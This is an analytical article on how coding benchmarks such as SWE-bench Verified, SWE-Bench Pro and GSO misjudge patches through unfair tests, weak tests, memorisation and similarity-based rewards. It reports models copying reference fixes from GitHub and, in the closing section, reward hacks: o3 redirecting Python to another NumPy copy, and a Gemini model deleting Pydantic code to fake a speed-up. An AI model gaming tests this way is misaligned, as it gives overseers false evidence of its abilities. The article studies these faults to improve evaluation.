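### Why METR found only one case in 27

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found far fewer unfair rejections. In a study of code review, it had maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the Verified tests. The tests had rejected a valid patch for one of the 27 issues, or 3.7%. METR used this result to support treating all failed patches as wrong in its main analysis.

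OpenAI checked whether a task's tests would reject correct solutions, while METR checked whether particular failed patches were acceptable. If a model submits a wrong patch to a task with unfair tests, the task counts towards OpenAI's figure but not METR's. METR's maintainers could also reject a working patch because of its style.

The samples differed even more. OpenAI started from tasks that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests are more common among such tasks. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a secondary check, and METR notes that it did not choose them at random. They came only from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, so Django, SymPy and Pylint were not represented. Even if the sample had been random, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 19%.

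The strength of the model matters too, as a simple calculation shows. Let $u$ be the share of tasks with unfair tests, and suppose that those tests reject every correct patch a model writes. Let $c$ be the share of tasks for which the model writes a correct patch, and suppose that this share is the same for fair and unfair tasks. The model then fails a share $1-c$ of all tasks through its own errors and a share $uc$ because of the tests. The tests are to blame for this fraction of its failures:

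$$f=\frac{uc}{1-c+uc}$$

With $u=0.16$, the tests cause about 10% of failures for a model that writes correct patches for 40% of tasks, and 59% for a model that writes correct patches for 90%. Both assumptions are too simple, so the 59% is close to OpenAI's figure partly by luck. But in general, the tests should cause a larger share of failures as models get stronger, so a benchmark can go from looking mostly fair to looking mostly unfair without any change to the tests. METR's study included models going back to mid-2024, so its figure is a poor guide to current models' failures.

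### How memorised solutions hide unfair tests

A model can pass an unfair test if its training data included the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, has tests that require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a reference to an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django did introduce the parameter in version 4.1.

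A model could also guess a missing name, or work it out from how the project names similar things, so not all of the 31 solutions are proof of memorization. OpenAI looked for more direct evidence by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the answers, so another model checked that it had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce parts of the human fix or the problem statement for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, produced the change from `$` to `\Z` that fixed Django's username check.

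OpenAI did not publish an overall leakage rate, but *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) gives one. The researchers showed models a task's identifier and fragments of the issue, without the code, and asked what they remembered about the fix. Every model showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks in Verified and could recall content from the patch or the tests on more than 18%. The 18% figure is more informative because a model that knows Django well might guess the right file from the issue alone.

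Memorisation affects unfair tasks more than fair ones. A capable model can solve a fair task without having seen the fix, but on a task like pylint-4551, a model that has memorised the name `get_annotation` has a large advantage over an equally capable one that hasn't. OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. Memorisation also makes the faults harder to find, because auditors usually start with the tasks that models fail, and a model that has memorised the answer passes.

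### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI published its audit of SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026. An automated filter used the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts by models to select 286 of the 731 public tasks for two reviews. In one, AI agents with access to the code ran tests and investigated the failures, and a researcher made the final decision. This review classed 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. The estimate of about 30% that led OpenAI to withdraw its recommendation is based on these results.

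Some tests reject correct solutions because of tiny faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, in which the instructions call for a single space but the hidden test expects two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, criticizes OpenAI for not publishing its verdicts on individual tasks. Outsiders therefore can't check the verdicts or recalculate scores without the broken tasks. But other reviews broadly agree with OpenAI's. Scale AI and Reflection AI repaired Pro and described the work in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026). They found 141 tasks whose main fault was a test that required something the instructions never stated, and 15 more whose instructions contradicted the tests, together 21%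 of the benchmark. A reader who commented on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* had audited the whole public set and estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve, a startup that makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, found wrong verdicts on roughly a third of the attempts it reviewed, counting both wrong passes and wrong failures.

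Correct patches also failed on Pro for reasons unrelated to what the tests checked. In one task from Flipt, every correct patch had to update a configuration file that the hidden tests also changed. The grading script could not combine the two edits, so it stopped and recorded a failure. Dan and colleagues traced 44 failed runs by two models to this fault.

### How can a model score 80% if 30% of the tasks are broken?

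If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 70%, yet the best score on Pro had reached 80.3% before the audit came out. This is partly because some broken tasks are too easy, with tests that check too little and let incomplete patches pass. OpenAI's engineers listed this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and its agent review put the figure at 4.1%. Without those tasks, 23–25% of the benchmark has faults that could make a correct patch fail, according to the two reviews. If all of these remaining tasks were impossible, scores would still be limited to about 77%.

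Models can score above that limit because broken tasks are often solvable. If a test accepts only one of two reasonable behaviours, models that choose the other will fail, but the rest can still pass. The top submissions solved an average of 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged in Verified. If models solved a quarter of Pro's tasks at that rate and all the others perfectly, they would score about 83%.

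Models also found the human fixes. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. When access to GitHub was blocked, it solved only 237 of them. The difference of 114 tasks is nearly 16% of the benchmark. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped Pro from its coding index in June because some models were copying fixes from the projects' commit histories. Blocking the network doesn't prevent a model from using what it memorised in training. Ganhotra quotes notes in the launch announcements for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 that acknowledge signs of memorisation in Pro.

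Unfair tests therefore lowered scores on Pro, while weak tests, copying and memory raised them. The 80.3% is the net result, and nobody can work out the size of each effect from the score alone.

Repairing the tasks gives a better idea of what the models could do. In one task from vuls, a program that scans computers for security flaws, the hidden test expects an application with an unreadable name to appear as `Sample`. The original instructions do not mention removing the `.app` ending, and models reported `Sample.app`. No system solved the task in the original trials, but all five that the researchers tested solved it once the instructions said to remove the ending. The researchers followed up 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Every system had failed 18 of these before the repair, and afterwards all the leading systems solved 15 of the 18. On the full repaired benchmark, with 89 tasks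 removed and the network closed, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4%. It may have memorised some of the answers, but it was clearly able to write most of the solutions that the old version had marked as failures.

### What it costs to state the missing details

Telling the model what the tests expect can make them fairer, but the instructions can miss details. If the pylint-4551 prompt asked for a function called `get_annotation` in the right file, it would be fair for the tests to import it. Pro's original lists of requirements were meant to provide this kind of information, but they omitted details like the `.app` ending. Aggarwal and Hu's judges read those lists along with the issues and still flagged 35% of Pro's public tasks, although the researchers had no set of known fair Pro tasks for measuring false alarms.

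Dan and colleagues used a stricter repair procedure. If a hidden test checks a behaviour that the reference patch adds, the instructions must state that behaviour but not how the patch implements it. After their engineers edited a task, another engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch wrote a solution from the new text alone. The edit went into the benchmark only if that solution passed. This step tests whether the instructions contain enough information, which the usual validation with the reference patch cannot do.

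The procedure doesn't work well when a test checks how the human happened to write the code, because an accurate description of what the test requires gives away the solution. The team discarded 22 tasks with unstated requirements for faults of this kind. They also removed hints from prompts that already said too much, such as one that told the model to update the error handling around a particular call inside a particular function. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* calls this "requirements inflation" and gives an example in which the prompt specifies details of the human solution that the tests don't check. Reviewers do not always agree on how much detail is too much. Dan and colleagues' engineers rejected 26 claims that a prompt leaked its solution, more than they rejected for any other type of fault.

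Even a well-judged list of requirements makes the task less realistic. A programmer working on an ordinary issue has to find out what the user needs, decide how the software should behave in cases the user didn't mention, and choose names that fit the project. A detailed prompt already includes many of those decisions, so the test measures how well a model implements a specification. That is useful, but SWE-bench was designed to measure how well a model resolves real issues. Fair prompts also leave less room for scores to differ. The 11 systems that Dan and colleagues tested scored between 87.2% and 99.4%, and they had to pick out 51 hard tasks to separate the systems clearly.

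One could instead keep the original issue and loosen the tests, as Aggarwal and Hu did. But for the Pylint task about where to save data, Claude's loosened test accepts almost any folder with "pylint" in its path, including `/tmp/pylint`, even though nothing in the issue supports saving data there. Dan and colleagues refused to loosen tests to match the instructions, arguing that this changes what the benchmark measures. Other researchers adapt the tests to each submitted patch, so models are no longer all graded on the same tests.

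After the Pro audit, OpenAI called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. That would avoid mismatches between old issues and old pull requests, but people who write a task from scratch can also leave things out. *TestJack* (2026) examined the 113 tasks in DeepSWE and found that 29 (25.7%) had underspecified prompts. In each, the reference solution met a requirement that was missing from the prompt and that most of the models with passing solutions did not meet. DeepSWE's tests accepted those solutions, but stricter tests based on the reference solution would have rejected them.

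## How often do the tests accept wrong solutions?

Researchers in automated program repair encountered this problem years before coding agents existed. GenProg, a well-known repair program from that period, made small changes to a faulty C program by deleting code or copying it from elsewhere in the project. It ran the tests on each version and reported the bug as fixed if every test passed. Its developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs.

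In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined GenProg's patches and found correct ones for only 2 of the 105 bugs. For 37 of the 55 bugs GenProg had supposedly fixed, no reported patch gave the right output even on the test inputs. Some of the test scripts didn't check the output, only that the program ended with exit code 0, the usual signal for a normal finish. GenProg also produced 110 patches that gave the right output on every test input, but 104 of these just removed functionality, for example by deleting a block of code or making a function return early.

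The researchers built Kali, a repair program that can only remove functionality, to see how little a patch had to do to pass the tests. Kali found passing patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3, while GenProg found passing patches for 18 and correct ones for 2. When the researchers added tests that exposed GenProg's wrong patches and ran it again, it found no patches.

Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured the same weakness with two independent sets of tests. They collected 998 faulty versions of six small C programs from student homework. The instructor had written one set of tests from the assignment, and the researchers generated most of the other set with a tool that tries to run every branch of a correct solution. The repair program GenProg could use only the instructor's tests. Its patches passed all of those by definition, but the median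 patch passed only 75% of the other set. Patches built with fewer tests did worse. The students' own fixes also often passed the instructor's tests but failed the others, and the repair programs did no worse than the students.

Coding agents are far better programmers than GenProg, but they can still make mistakes that no test covers, even when they aren't deliberately gaming the tests.

### Why tests for one patch miss the mistakes in others

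A contributor who adds a test to a pull request wants to confirm that their own fix works, and has little reason to test for mistakes they didn't make. The maintainers read the code before they merge it, so the test is only part of their evidence. In a benchmark, the same test is used to grade hundreds of patches that nobody reads.

The tests may never run some of the changed code. Dan and colleagues found a task from Flipt in which the human patch adds a cache, which stores recent results so the program doesn't have to look them up again. The tests cover only what happens when the cache runs into an error. A model could therefore pass with a `setJSON` function that stores nothing and a `getJSON` function that never finds anything.

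Running the code isn't enough either, because a test may use an input for which the right and wrong versions give the same answer. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Seaborn, a Python library for statistical charts. The issue requires the `PolyFit` function, which fits a curve through data points, to handle missing values in `x` and `y`. A patch from an IBM agent removes the missing values from each list separately and raises an error if the lists then differ in length. The original test has missing values in both lists, so the patch passes. If only `x` has a missing value, the patched function raises the error, so it clearly fails to do what the issue asks.

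### How SWE-ABS strengthens the tests

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to find such mistakes in SWE-bench Verified. The system adds tests to each task, then reruns patches that had already passed.

GPT-5 first receives the issue, the reference patch and the original tests, along with a command line for running code. It writes new tests for unusual cases and runs them on the code with the reference patch applied. If a test fails, GPT-5 is instructed to adjust the inputs or expected outputs until the tests pass.

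The model then reviews its own tests for details that come from the reference patch, not the issue, such as exact error messages or an order that nobody requested. One task involves fixing a misleading error message in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. GPT-5 first wrote a test that required the exact text of the new message. After the review, the test required only a few fragments, including "expected", "found" and the names of the two columns. That is an improvement, but a patch with a clear message like "the required column 'time' is missing" would still fail.

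Next, the system looks for relevant code that the tests do not run. It uses program slicing, which traces how values move through a program. Starting from the lines that the patch changed, the slice includes earlier lines that supply values to them and later lines that use the results. To keep this manageable, the system stays within the function or class that contains the change. If $L$ is the set of lines in the slice and $E$ is the set of lines that the tests run, the coverage is

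$$\frac{|E\cap L|}{|L|}$$

The system shows GPT-5 the lines in $L$ that are missing from $E$ and asks for tests that reach them.

Coverage can't detect gaps like the one in the Seaborn test, where the code runs but the input is too easy. To find these, the system has a model write up to two altered versions of the reference patch per task, called mutants, that should be wrong but still pass the original tests. In another Astropy task, the program must ignore capitalisation when it reads a file format in which "NO" marks a missing value. The reference patch converts each value to capitals before comparing it. One mutant accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No", and it passes the original tests because they use only "NO" and "no".

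Three language models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the reference patch. In a check of 100 mutants, their verdicts on behaviour matched human labels 98% of the time. If a wrong mutant passes all the tests so far, a model writes a test that rejects it. If a mutant equivalent to the reference patch fails, the model loosens the test that rejected it. The process costs about $2.50 per task.

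### What happened to the leaderboard

Yu, Cao and colleagues retested 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 highest-scoring agents on the Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. The top agent, TRAE with the Doubao-Seed-Code model, fell from first place to fifth as its score dropped from 78.80% to 62.20%. On average, the agents' scores fell by 14.56 percentage points.

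All 30 agents changed position. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.82, where 1 would mean an unchanged order and 0 no relation. But the original scores were all within 8.4 points of one another, so a small change in score could move an agent several places. The researchers also reran 29 models that had used the same simple agent program and scored from 8% to 74.4%. None moved more than three places, and the published ranks give a correlation of about 0.99. Weak tests therefore make it hard to rank models with similar scores, but they still separate strong models from weak ones.

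The researchers ran a smaller experiment on 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks that at least one agent had solved. On 97 of them, the new tests rejected at least one patch that had passed the original tests, and scores on the sample fell by an average of 16.46 points. Pro was much harder than Verified at the time, with a top score of 45.89%, but its tests were apparently no better at catching mistakes.

People who audited Pro by hand found far fewer tasks with weak tests. Dan and colleagues classed only 34 of its 731 tasks that way, and both of OpenAI's reviews put the share below 10%. The definitions partly explain the gap. The auditors looked for tests that leave part of the requested change unchecked, while SWE-ABS counts a task as soon as one patch from any of 13 agents fails a new test. Reasonable tests can still miss one agent's unusual mistake. Some of SWE-ABS's new tests may also be unfair.

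### Why UTBoost found so much less

Yu, Zhu and colleagues had tried a similar idea a year earlier with a tool called UTBoost. It uses GPT-4o to find the files, functions and lines where new tests belong and then write the tests. GPT-4o receives the issue, the original tests and the surrounding code, but not the reference patch. UTBoost runs the new tests on the reference patch and an agent's patch, and two of the researchers reviewed the cases where the results differed.

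Yu, Cao and colleagues ran UTBoost's tests on the same 11,041 patches:

| Added tests | Tasks with a newly rejected patch | Patches rejected | Average fall in score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 10 of 500 | 105 (1.0%) | 0.70 points | 0.98 |
| SWE-ABS, leaving out 53 suspect tasks | 206 of 500 | 1,683 (15.2%) | 11.22 points | 0.86 |
| SWE-ABS | 251 of 500 | 2,184 (19.8%) | 14.56 points | 0.82 |

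The comparison is slightly unfair to UTBoost, because newer agents probably avoid some of the mistakes that its tests catch. In its own study, on agents from 2024, UTBoost found 26 tasks with insufficient tests, and its new tests rejected 92 of the 584 patches that had passed the original tests for those tasks.

Even so, SWE-ABS's 251 is nearly ten times UTBoost's 26. Slicing and mutants can't explain most of the difference, because the first batch of SWE-ABS tests, written before either step, already rejected patches on 190 tasks and lowered scores by 10.34 points. Slicing raised the number of tasks only to 198, and the mutants raised it to 251. The main cause is most likely a stronger model that can run its tests as it works and see the reference patch. Seeing that patch makes it easier to find real mistakes, but also to write tests that only the reference patch was ever meant to pass.

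UTBoost also traced some false acceptances to the script that SWE-bench uses to read test names and results from a text log. When Django prints a test's name on one line and its description and result on the next, the script records the description as the name, for example "Regression for #9362". Yu, Zhu and colleagues wrote a better script, which changed the lists of tests for 271 of the 500 Verified tasks. With the corrected lists, 79 previously accepted patches failed.

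### Are the rejected patches really wrong?

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding tests can lower a score but not raise it, because a patch that passes the larger set must also pass the original tests. A lower score is therefore not evidence that the new tests are better, since they might be rejecting either wrong patches or correct ones that differ from the human's.

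SWE-ABS can't tell these apart by itself, because each new test's expected result comes from the reference patch. Yu, Cao and colleagues read the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 tasks had tests tied to details of the reference patch. One task was to fix a crash in Pytest, a Python testing tool, that occurred when it tried to display certain binary values. The human fix calls a function that shortens long values, with the limit set to 42 characters instead of the default 240. The issue doesn't require this limit, but a new test rejected any output longer than 42 characters.

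The researchers revised or removed such tests before calculating the main results. The corrected tasks make up about 11% of the benchmark but still account for 501 of the 2,184 rejections, or 23%. A cautious reader might therefore prefer the 15.2% in the table to the headline 19.8%.

The paper describes the 53 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. Wu and colleagues object that this is a share of tasks, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. Nobody measured the second figure. Yu, Cao and colleagues examined 100 rejected patches by hand, but they sorted them by type of error. The largest groups were logic errors (47) and incomplete fixes (35), and none of the six categories was for correct patches.

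Many of the rejections are surely right. In one Sphinx task, an agent's patch turns the expression `A[()]` into `A[]`, which isn't valid Python, so the patch is wrong whatever the human wrote.

The paper's leading example, django-10973, is harder to judge. The requested change would make Django's command for opening the PostgreSQL database's command-line program use Python's `subprocess.run` and pass the password in an environment variable, which must be text. The reference patch converts the password to text with `str(passwd)`, while patches from 25 agents use `passwd` as it is. Both versions work if the password is already text, as in the original test, but the agents' version fails if someone has entered it in Django's settings as a number, without quotation marks. The new test uses a number and rejects all 25 patches.

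Yu, Cao and colleagues argue that the agents missed a real requirement, because environment variables must be text. That is true of the variables, but it doesn't follow that Django has to accept a number as a password. The paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention passwords that aren't text. Converting the password to text looks like a sensible precaution by the human programmer, and a reviewer might well ask for it. But the requirement to accept numbers comes from the reference patch, and 25 of the 30 leading agents left the conversion out, which suggests that the issue doesn't convey the requirement.

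Trying a numeric password on the old code could still settle the case, but the paper does not do this. If the old code accepted it, the agents broke something that worked, and the new test is fair.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,854 distinct passing patches that a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote for tasks from SWE-Gym. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judged each patch without seeing the reference patch or the tests. A patch counted as wrong only if both models judged it incorrect and a script confirmed the error by giving the same output on the old code and the reference patch but a different output on the patch being judged. Because the old code has to agree with the reference patch, this rule can't count a patch as wrong for not matching behavior that the reference patch introduced.

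By this stricter standard, 26.1% of the passing patches were wrong and 37.3% were undetermined. The two models agreed that the remaining 37% or so were correct. Two of the researchers checked 15 of the patches labeled wrong; one found 10 incorrect and the other found 12. If those rates held for the rest, the 26.1% would fall to about 17–21%, but 15 patches is a very small sample.

The rule also misses incomplete fixes. If a patch fixes only half of a bug, the old code and the reference patch disagree on the other half, because the old code is wrong there. In the SWE-ABS sample, 35 of the 100 rejected patches were incomplete fixes. Wu and colleagues describe a similar result from older repair research, where tests that copied the program's existing behaviour prevented many new bugs but did little to prevent incomplete fixes.

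Other evidence confirms that strict tests can reject correct patches. Wu and colleagues report on a study that ran generated tests on 257 patches that people had labelled correct. The tests rejected 16 of them, and on inspection ten of those patches were wrong and six were correct. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, where models wrote tests without the official ones to guide them, GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected 88.57% of the patches that the official tests reject, but accepted only 50.20% of those that the official tests accept. Claude Opus 4.8's tests were more balanced, with rates of 74.12% and 76.47%.

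For the leading agents of 2025, probably between 10% and 20% of the patches that passed Verified were wrong. Wang and colleagues estimated 11% with PatchDiff, which is probably too low because they counted every undecided patch as correct. The 20% from SWE-ABS is probably too high because it includes cases like the Django one as errors. Newer models may have a different rate.

### Correcting a score for both kinds of error

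Suppose a model writes correct patches for a share $s$ of tasks. Let $a$ be the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong patches that pass the tests, and let $b$ be the false rejection rate, the share of correct patches that fail. The observed score $o$ is then

$$o=(1-b)\,s+a\,(1-s)$$

The first term is the correct patches that pass, and the second is the wrong patches that pass. Solving for $s$ gives the true score:

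$$s=\frac{o-a}{1-a-b}$$

This correction works as long as $a+b$ is less than 1. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

As an illustration, take a benchmark of 1,000 tasks and a model that writes correct patches for 700 of them. Let $b$ be 5% and $a$ be 40%. The tests reject 35 of the correct patches and accept 665. They also accept 120 of the 300 wrong ones. The model's score is 785 out of 1,000, or 78.5%, and the formula recovers the true value:

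$$s=\frac{0.785-0.40}{1-0.40-0.05}=0.70$$

In this example, 120 of the 785 accepted patches are wrong, which is 15.3%. Studies like SWE-ABS report this kind of figure, the share of accepted patches that are wrong. The formula instead needs $a$, the share of wrong patches that the tests accept, which is 40% here. Using 0.153 for $a$ would give a corrected score of 79.3%, which is higher than the uncorrected score.

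If $w$ is the share of accepted patches that are wrong, the right formula is

$$s=\frac{o\,(1-w)}{1-b}$$

With $w=0.153$ and $b=0.05$, this gives 70% again. Unfair tests can offset weak ones. If $b$ were also 0.153, the two errors would cancel, and the observed score would be exactly right even though the tests had misjudged many individual patches.

Nor can one measure $a$ once and apply it to every model. The SWE-ABS results for models that used the same agent program make it possible to estimate both figures, if one assumes that the strengthened tests are always right and that the original tests rejected no correct patches:

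| Model | Original score | Strengthened score | Accepted patches that are wrong ($w$) | Wrong patches that pass ($a$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.4% | 58.0% | 22% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 40.8% | 24% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 16.8% | 28% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.0% | 5.6% | 30% | 3% |

The tests are the same in every row, but the false acceptance rate rises from 3% to 39% as the models get stronger. A weak model's wrong patches probably don't fix even the case described in the issue, so the original tests catch nearly all of them. When a strong model is wrong, it has more often fixed that case but missed another, a mistake that a contributor's test tends to miss too. Correcting a model's score therefore requires checking a sample of that model's own patches.

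## Is the human solution the best one available?

A human patch can be correct without being the best possible, because somebody could still write one that is faster, simpler or more robust. This must be common, since contributors have limited time and maintainers merge patches that are good enough.

Under the SWE-bench rule, the reference patch scores 1, the maximum. Any other patch that passes the same tests also scores 1, whether it is better or worse than the reference. This does little harm if one only wants to know whether a model can resolve an issue. But the score can't show whether a model writes better patches than the human programmer, and a model trained on it gets no extra reward for writing them.

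A better design can also fail if the tests depend on the human's design. In the Pylint task whose tests import `get_annotation`, a patch that made such a function unnecessary would fail.

### Rewards for resembling the human patch

A grader that compares a patch's text with the human's goes further, because any departure from the human patch lowers the score. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, trained a model this way at Meta. Their reward for a patch $p$ was

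$$R(p)=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the format is wrong}\\ \mathrm{sim}(p,p^*) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The similarity comes from `SequenceMatcher`, a standard Python tool for comparing texts. It finds the longest run of characters that two texts share, then searches the text on either side of that run in the same way. If $M$ is the number of matching characters and $T$ is the combined length of the two texts, then

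$$\mathrm{sim}=\frac{2M}{T}$$

Suppose the human fix is the single line `x = x + 1`, where `x` is a number. If a model writes the equivalent line `x += 1`, five characters match out of 15 in the two lines combined, so the similarity is 2 × 5/15, or 0.67. If it writes `x = x - 1`, which subtracts instead of adding, eight characters match out of 18, so the similarity is 2 × 8/18, or 0.89. Real patches are much longer, but the same calculation can still score a wrong fix above a correct one.

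A big advantage of this method is that it doesn't require running the code. The researchers could draw their training tasks from about 11 million merged pull requests without installing old projects or finding usable tests.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. For each issue, the model received the issue and the full contents of the files the human had changed, mixed with some the human hadn't, and made 16 attempts at a fix. Training makes the attempts with above-average rewards for their group more likely in future. A correct fix that looks unlike the human's can score below that average, in which case training makes the model less likely to write it again. The researchers acknowledge that their reward may discourage functionally equivalent solutions.

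The trained model resolved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, the best result at the time for a model under 100 billion parameters. It wrote 500 patches for each task, and the system chose one with the help of tests the model had also written. In a simpler comparison, each model got the right files and one attempt. The original Llama solved 5.4% of the tasks, a version fine-tuned on worked examples solved 29.6%, and the SWE-RL version solved 34.8%. Much of the gain over the original came from correct formatting, because the original produced a correctly formatted edit only 12.2% of the time. But the fine-tuned version made slightly fewer formatting errors than the SWE-RL version, so the SWE-RL version's five-point lead probably reflects better repairs.

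Similarity to the human patch is apparently a useful signal for a fairly weak model, because most of the model's differences from that patch are mistakes. The signal should become less useful as models improve and more of the differences are valid alternatives.

Another experiment gave the model a reward of 1 for an exact copy of the human patch and 0 for anything else. The model learned less, and its average reward was still close to zero at the end of training. It almost never reproduced the human patch, because programmers can write most fixes in many ways.

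Later systems mostly returned to tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, lists DeepSWE (a trained agent, not Datacurve's benchmark of the same name) and SWE-Swiss among the systems that rely on test results. R2E-Gym combines tests with a model that judges patches without running them. Masud and colleagues advise using tests as the main reward wherever they exist and similarity only as a supplement. Wei and colleagues planned to add test execution themselves. Automatically built environments like those in SWE-Universe have since removed much of the original reason for not running tests.

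### Three ways to score a faster patch

Pass/fail tests don't penalise a patch for looking different from the human one, but they can't give a better patch a higher score. That requires a measurable quality, and speed is the easiest to measure. Three benchmarks use changes that programmers made to speed up real projects. A model has to make the same code faster without changing what it does. Correctness is easier to define here than in a bug fix, because the old code's behaviour is the standard.

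*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses the human's speed as a threshold. A patch succeeds on one of its 102 tasks if it passes the correctness checks and reaches at least 95% of the human version's speed. If a task has several timing tests, the results are combined with a harmonic mean, which is the number of tests divided by the sum of $1/s$ over the individual speed-ups $s$. A patch that makes one test 1,000 times faster and another ten times slower has a geometric mean speed-up of 10 but a harmonic mean of only 0.2.

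In *SWE-fficiency*, Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) score a model on each of 498 tasks by dividing its speed-up by the human's. A patch that breaks a test gets the same score as no patch. They chose pull requests that left the tests unchanged, so the tests were not written to fit the human's new code.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Perf*, call the human patch a "gold standard" but don't use it to calculate the score. They score a patch on each of their 140 tasks by the percentage of running time it saves, and report the human patch's percentage for comparison. To allow for noise, they time each test over 20 runs and count only the largest saving that is still statistically significant.

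Suppose a workload takes 12 seconds on the old code and 4 seconds with the human patch. Ignoring noise, the three benchmarks would score correct patches as follows:

| Patch | Running time | GSO | SWE-fficiency | SWE-Perf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 12 s | 0 | 0.33 | 0% |
| Slower than the human's | 6 s | 0 | 0.67 | 50% |
| The human's | 4 s | 1 | 1.00 | 67% |
| Twice as fast as the human's | 2 s | 1 | 2.00 | 83% |

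The threshold gives the last two patches the same score, while the ratio gives the faster one twice the score of the slower one. An ordinary pass/fail test of behaviour would give all four patches a 1, including the one that changes nothing.

The benchmark's makers defend the ratio in a blog post for OpenHands (2026), an open-source coding agent. They argue that if an expert makes a function ten times faster and a model makes it only 1.1 times faster, counting the model's patch as a success hides most of the difference. That is a good argument against counting every improvement as a success, but GSO's 95% threshold would reject the model's patch too. The ratio's advantage over GSO is that it can show how far a model has surpassed the human.

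Much of that advantage disappears when SWE-fficiency combines its tasks, because it uses a harmonic mean there as well. Take a model that is twice as fast as the human on 99 tasks out of 100 and gets the minimum score of 0.001 on the last one. Its overall score is

$$\frac{100}{99/2+1/0.001}\approx 0.095$$

This looks like a model with a tenth of the human's ability. The minimum score is realistic because a model gets it whenever it fails a task where the human's speed-up was 1,000-fold or more. The largest human speed-up in the dataset is about 249,000-fold.

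### Have models beaten the human patches?

Models have beaten the expert's solution on many tasks. In the SWE-fficiency results, GPT-5.2 wrote a correct patch that was faster than the expert's on 52% of the tasks, but its overall score was only 0.148. Claude 4.5 Opus had the best overall score, 0.225, and beat the expert on 43%. Ma and colleagues report that models reach less than 0.23 times the expert speed-up on average. This average is a harmonic mean, and it could easily mislead readers into thinking that models rarely match the experts. The data site LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* page lists a newer score of 0.348, for MiniMax M3.

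Scores on GSO have risen quickly. In the original paper, the best model, Claude 4, succeeded on fewer than 5% of the tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* page, which collects results from the benchmark's official reports, lists 44.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.2% for GPT-5.5. A task counts as a success if the model roughly matches or beats the human, so these scores don't distinguish matching from beating.

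On SWE-Perf, the human patches cut running time by 10.85%, while the best agent cut it by 2.26%. That agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gap is weak evidence about current models. Even that agent did slightly better than the humans on tasks from scikit-learn.

In one GSO task, the Python imaging library Pillow counted the images, or frames, in a TIFF file by loading them one after another. The human contributor added a simple check. Each frame's header contains the location of the next, so OpenAI's o4-mini wrote code that follows these links and counts the frames without loading any images. The work now grows in proportion to the number of frames $n$ instead of $n^2$, and Shetty and colleagues report a speed-up of about 4.2 times. In another task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's code calculated the exact amount of memory it needed at the start, while the human's code repeatedly enlarged its arrays.

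Some successful model patches were worse than the human's. In a network-streams task, o4-mini added a shortcut for idle streams, while the human redesigned the whole buffering system. In a sorting task, the human moved the improvement into shared code, which also improved other sorting operations. GSO counts all of these model patches as successes, whether their design was better or worse than the human's.

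### Faking a speed-up

Code can also run much faster because it no longer does all of its work. Shetty and Jain (2025), in *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*, had GPT-5 compare each model's patch with the tests and the expert's patch, and vote several times on whether the model's patch gamed the benchmark. On average, GPT-5 flagged 30% of the attempts, and 18% of all attempts passed the correctness tests despite being flagged. The 95% speed threshold removed most of these, leaving a rate of 1–5%. The leaderboard now offers adjusted scores, which moved o3 from second to sixth.

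In one of the worst cases, a NumPy task, o3 added a file that runs whenever Python starts and makes it load a different copy of NumPy, so the benchmark never timed the code o3 was supposed to improve. In another, a Gemini model sped up Pydantic, a data-checking library, by deleting the code that registers new classes. Python could then no longer save objects of those classes, but no test checked for this.

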